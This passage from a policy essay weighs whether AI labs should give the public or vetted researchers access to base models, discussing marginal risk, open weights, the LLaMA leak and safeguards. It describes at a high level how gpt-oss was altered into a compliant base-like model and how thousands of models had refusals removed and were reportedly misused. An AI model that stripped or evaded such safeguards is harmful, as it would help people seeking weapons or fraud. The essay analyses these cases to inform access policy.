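Commentators infer the motive from how labs treat their models in general. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that a lab with a narrow lead may do best to keep its strongest models for its own products. In *The Great Segmentation*, the investor Tunguz describes labs cutting off rivals, and notes that OpenAI ended the coding company Cursor's API access in November 2026 after SpaceX bought it. OpenAI cited earlier breaches of contract. Neither writer discusses base models specifically.

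The motive is also less convincing for hosted access than for open weights, because a competitor never obtains the parameters. It could collect the model's output as training data, but it can already do that with an assistant. It can also start from existing open models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family, accounted for 69% of new adaptations of open models by February 2026.

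Competition might better explain why some open-weight developers hold back their largest base models. When Alibaba released Qwen 3 in 2025, it published base versions of most of the models, but not of the 32-billion-parameter model or the largest one. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the Allen Institute's Olmo models, called the omission surprising in Interconnects' *Qwen 3* (2025). Alibaba may have wanted to stop others from building on its best work, but this is also a guess.

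Lambert earlier argued that competition would push companies to offer base models. In Interconnects' *LLMs are computing platforms*, he compared a base model to infrastructure such as cloud computing, on which other companies build products. He thought a platform needs the raw model more than a chatbot does, and a company that moderated the raw model would lose business to one that didn't. He thought safety filters belonged mainly in the finished products, whose makers can better foresee what might go wrong. He predicted that labs would eventually publish the weights of filtered chat models but offer the strongest base models only through APIs, because these models had to be unfiltered and releasing their weights might be unsafe.

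The leading closed labs have so far done almost the opposite of what Lambert forecast, and most developers seem content to build on the labs' assistants. Lambert said his forecast was at least years away, however, and the pressure he described depends on enough customers wanting the raw model. Researchers and some writers want it, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not yet found them worth competing for.

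## The case for access: downloadable models and vetted researchers

Some people who favour access want the closed labs to sell base models to anyone, arguing that strong ones are already free to download. Others ask only that the labs give researchers access after checking their identities and plans. The argument for general sale depends on marginal risk.

### What one more base model would add

The marginal risk of a release is the expected harm with it minus the expected harm without it. If a closed lab hosted a base model tomorrow, malicious users would already have DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, many smaller base models and thousands of assistants modified to stop refusing requests. A person who switched from one of these to the lab's model would do more harm only if the new model were more capable. The switch might even reduce harm, since the lab could log the prompts and close the account. A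 person who would otherwise have used no such model matters more, because any harm they did with it would be added harm.

Hosting a base model adds some risk even when an equally capable model can be downloaded, because some people would misuse a hosted model but would not run one themselves. There are probably few such people for small models, which run on a cheap laptop. But a model the size of V4-Pro-Base needs a large rented server, while a hosted equivalent would need only an account and a way to pay.

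Withholding a base model doesn't always keep one out of circulation, as OpenAI's gpt-oss showed. On August 5, 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two post-trained models and no base versions. Less than two weeks later, VentureBeat (2025) reported that Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and researcher at Meta, had published an altered version of the smaller model that behaved much like a base model. It continued ordinary text and complied with requests that the original refused, including for help with weapons and illegal activities. In short tests, it also reproduced three of the six book excerpts Morris tried.

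Morris said he had recovered the original base model's "distribution", meaning the probabilities it gives to possible continuations, "with some error". He did not claim to have recovered its parameters. Traces of post-training remained, and the reconstructed model sometimes still acted like a polite chatbot when prompts were formatted as conversations. Because the reconstruction may differ from the real base model in unknown ways, it is less useful to a researcher studying what pretraining alone produces than to someone who only wants a model that complies. When a developer publishes an assistant's weights but not the base model, researchers may therefore lose more than malicious users do.

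OpenAI had prepared for this kind of alteration by testing a copy of the larger model that it had trained to comply, so its decision to release gpt-oss did not depend on refusals alone. Nobody outside the labs can alter a hosted model such as Claude in this way, because they don't have its parameters. The gpt-oss case therefore provides little evidence about the base models behind closed assistants.

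### What the record of harm can show

The closest thing to a record of harm involves assistants whose refusals have been removed, which are probably more convenient for a malicious user than base models. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, from May 2026, reported that the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by one common technique, up from about 600 in 2024.

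NPR's evidence of misuse was anecdotal. Some people on X said they had made pornography with uncensored models. Someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building in the United States. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted help with scam calls got a recommendation for a tool that removes refusals. NPR did not connect any of these cases to a completed attack. It also noted that people had used popular chatbots, with their guardrails in place, to plan mass violence.

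Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a counterterrorism research consortium in Nebraska, told NPR that he worried most that altered models would egg people on. He described a "bubbly persona" that praised a user's idea of building a bomb. That cheerfulness is left over from post-training, so a base model would not show it by default.

A lack of recorded harm is weak evidence that downloadable models are safe, because people run them on their own computers, where developers cannot see the prompts. Police may also never learn which software a criminal used. Still, if models without refusals often caused obvious disasters, some would probably have been reported by now, so the record counts against the more alarming predictions about the models available so far.

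The record provides almost no evidence about the risk of rare disasters. If such models raised the yearly chance of a catastrophic pandemic by 0.1 percentage points, the chance of getting through ten years without one of these extra pandemics would still be about 99% (0.999¹⁰). Ten years without one would therefore be almost as likely as if the models were harmless, even though most people would find the added risk unacceptable. The record also covers only past models, and a more capable one could be dangerous in new ways.

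### The frontier lead

The main reply to the argument from open weights is that the closed labs' models are better, so their base versions could offer more than what is already available. DeepSeek put its V4 model three to six months behind the leading frontier models on its release in April 2026, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. The International AI Safety Report, which NPR cited, put open-weight models less than a year behind.

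A gap of a few months can matter. Transformer reported that GPT-5.5, released at about the same time as V4, could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. The gap may also be wider for base models than for assistants, because DeepSeek and Moonshot AI apparently did not publish the base versions of their next major releases.

The base version of a frontier model may share much of its lead, at least on multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared two versions of GPT-4 on the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the post-trained model 74.0%. Post-training raised the score on the American law school admission test from 67% to 72%, but lowered the score on the SAT mathematics test from 91.4% to 86.2%. OpenAI could not compare written answers fairly, because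 its test method favoured a model that follows instructions.

GPT-4 acquired most of its exam knowledge before post-training, but newer assistants owe more of their ability to post-training. A frontier base model would therefore probably add the most risk where lack of knowledge is the main obstacle to misuse. This may include parts of biology, unless the developer has filtered the relevant material out of the training data.

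*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* is a forum post written soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It estimates that releasing open-weight models that could give amateurs significant help in making biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. Most of these expected deaths come from an added chance, "somewhat more than 0.1% per year", of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the author says killed about 30 million people.

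An added chance of exactly 0.1% would give 30,000 deaths a year (0.001 × 30 million). Reaching 100,000 deaths would require an added chance of about 0.33%, or some pandemics much deadlier than COVID-19. The author calls the estimate very uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how many reasonably competent people would attempt such an attack. One commenter pointed out that terrorists already have simpler ways to cause great damage and rarely use them.

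The estimate also uses a baseline in which closed models have good safeguards and no open-weight models are this capable. It therefore applies to open release as a whole. One more model would add much less if equally capable ones were already available.

### Why hosting changes the argument

In July 2026, after reports that American officials might ban companies from using Chinese open models, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a statement on the company's website opposing a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, but wrote that open-weight models may carry more risk than closed ones because they are very hard to guard or monitor and cannot be withdrawn after release. He wanted mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

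Amodei was replying in part to an open letter that many technology companies had signed in support of open weights. He disputed its claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that in biology, a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while developing a defence would take years.

His objection about withdrawal does not apply to hosted access. If a company discovers a serious problem with a base model it hosts, it can shut the model down that day, add a filter, or restrict the model to fewer users. But the company cannot take back a dangerous answer, so Amodei's concern about biology applies to hosted models too.

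The forum estimate's author thought that open-weight models of this ability would probably do more good than harm despite the expected deaths, because they let outsiders do safety research and make the public more aware of AI. But the author did not want to campaign for their release, and added that the benefits would be substantially lower if companies gave safety researchers better access. On this reasoning, hosted access for researchers could provide much of the benefit of open weights at a lower risk.

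### Why researchers want base models

A base model lets researchers see what post-training changed. If an assistant flatters its users, for example, researchers can check whether the base model does too. For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) interviewed 12 AI researchers and reviewed 66 papers on AI safety. One interviewee wanted to know how post-training alters behaviour that it did not directly target. Others had hypotheses they could not test because they did not know how a company had trained its model.

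Access to models affected which studies people did. Seven interviewees, all with main posts at universities, said that a lack of suitable models could stop a project. Twenty-six of the 37 papers from company researchers used only models that the company had built, compared with one of the 18 papers from academics.

Open models meet part of this need. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue that current closed models are, with some exceptions, unsuitable for scientific work because researchers know too little about how companies build and run them. But a researcher without a large server still depends on somebody else to host an open model. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) used the base version of Llama 3.1 405B through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models on other companies' computers. The model disappeared from the service before the main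 data collection, so the study had to use results from an earlier round in February.

### GPT-4-base and the LLaMA leak

OpenAI has already tried giving researchers access to a frontier base model. In 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, offered researchers the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI hosted on its own systems and made available selectively. One early user described the model in detail on a forum, reporting that it was far more capable than its predecessors but very sensitive to flaws in a prompt. That user was still waiting for OpenAI's permission to share the model's outputs, but Rivera and colleagues later published some.

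Accounts differ on how hard it was to get access. In *Model access for third parties*, a forum discussion from mid-2026, one participant recalled that OpenAI had handed the model out "liberally" and that outsiders could get access by sending a message on Slack. The participant added that most outsiders weren't interested, because the assistant was much more useful. Both accounts could be true if access was easy for people who knew someone at OpenAI and difficult for everyone else.

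OpenAI has apparently stopped offering GPT-4-base to new applicants, and it is unclear whether earlier users can still reach the model. Its application form for researchers once listed "GPT-4 Base Access", according to *Researcher Access Grant*, an applicant's post on OpenAI's community forum. The post mentions GPT-4o mini, so it dates from the second half of 2024 or later. The current programme, described in OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program*, offers up to $1,000 of credit for publicly available models and does not mention a base model. OpenAI did not list GPT-4-base in its retirement notices between October 2024 and July 2026, but it may not publish notices for models that were never on general sale.

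When Meta released its first LLaMA models in February 2023, it approved researchers individually but gave them the models' parameters. Within about a week someone had put the files online for anyone to download, and Meta could not get them back. Checking applicants had given little protection, because a single leak was enough to undo it. The researchers who used GPT-4-base had no such files to leak. They could have shared its outputs or their passwords, but OpenAI could have cut off their access.

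### Proposals for vetted access

*The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, published by Liang, Bommasani and colleagues in May 2022, proposed a board to review researchers' requests for access. A developer would announce which models were available, and a researcher would submit two or three pages on the purpose of the study, the type of access it needed and its possible harms. At least three reviewers, one of them from the developer, would assess the request. The board would then make a recommendation, which the developer could accept or reject, but others could see if the developer had rejected it.

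Bucknall and Trager recommended that companies build "research APIs" for approved researchers. These would show the probabilities behind a model's output, keep old versions available and let the researchers fine-tune models. They would also offer "model families", sets of related models that differ in one respect, such as how much fine-tuning they have had. A base model and the assistant made from it are one example. The proposal follows an approach called structured access, in which a provider controls how people use a model to prevent misuse and copying.

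A public body could also run such a service. In *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models*, Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane proposed that the US National AI Research Resource, then a planned government programme to give researchers data and computing power, also provide structured access to models.

OpenAI already runs a vetting scheme for biology research, which covers its ordinary models but not base models. According to OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, applicants must prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply for their organisation, and must have a research purpose that fits OpenAI's mission. They must also name someone to oversee use of the programme and report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend them whenever it thinks this is necessary. It could apply the same checks to researchers who want access to a base model.

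Some outsiders already use models with fewer safeguards than the public versions. *Model access for third parties* notes that OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, "railfree" access to GPT-5.6 Sol before the model's release. It also quotes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which tells developers to give evaluators suitable access, such as to the version with the fewest safety measures. That version may be a "helpful-only" model, which follows instructions like an assistant but has little or no training in refusal. A helpful-only model is probably more useful to a malicious person than a base model, so a lab that trusts an organisation with a helpful-only model has little safety reason to deny it a base model.

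### What each safeguard would do

A company serving a base model to researchers could host the model itself and combine identity checks, logging and filters. Identity checks address the objection that a public base model would help anyone who asked. They keep out anonymous users and make it easier to hold the others responsible, but they cannot reveal a qualified biologist's intentions or stop someone from stealing a password.

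Logging addresses the worry about undetected misuse. It would work better on a few hundred known researchers than on the general public, because the provider could compare each researcher's use of the model with their stated plans. But some researchers would dislike letting a lab see their unpublished ideas, so the provider might have to limit which employees could read the logs.

Filters address harms that closing an account would come too late to prevent, but they also block some legitimate work, which vetting could reduce. The provider could block dangerous biology for everyone by default and lift the block for approved projects that need it. Safeguards on assistants have already hindered researchers. In *Model access for third parties*, one researcher reported that cybersecurity safeguards had become a "huge issue" for the team's work on controlling AI systems.

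Hosting a model protects against a leak like LLaMA's and keeps the parameters away from competitors. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* noted that the offer, announced in July 2026, did not include the weights and training data that many AI researchers want. OpenAI and Anthropic say that restricting access to weights helps prevent misuse, but that does not explain why they withhold hosted base models, whose weights would stay on the company's servers.

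Hosting limits some research. People who study a model's internal workings often need to inspect and change its parameters or activity, which a text-only service doesn't allow. Liang and colleagues suggested that developers could let researchers work on the weights inside an environment they control. This would cost more to build than a text-only service.

### Cost, selection and publication

Researchers could share the cost of the servers, but vetting their applications adds staff time. OpenAI reviews requests for its research credits only once every three months. A small programme could probably do the same, although such long delays would be hard on students and anyone with a short grant.

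Selecting researchers fairly is harder. Outside groups have often obtained special access through individual employees at a lab, which favours people who already know someone there. Formal rules could create a different bias, since the biology programme requires an organisation with its own internal controls, which an independent researcher or a small university may not have. A board with outside members would help, but the labs may no longer be the only ones who decide. One participant in *Model access for third parties* wrote that access to a frontier developer's unreleased models may now need government approval.

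A lab that controls access can also influence what researchers publish. It has good reason to check a paper for dangerous instructions or confidential details, but it could use the same power to delay results that embarrass it. Even without a formal veto, researchers who need the model for their next study may hesitate to criticise its owner. An access agreement could reduce the problem by limiting the lab to specific security objections and setting a fixed deadline for raising them. It could also bar the lab from ending a researcher's access because of unwelcome findings.
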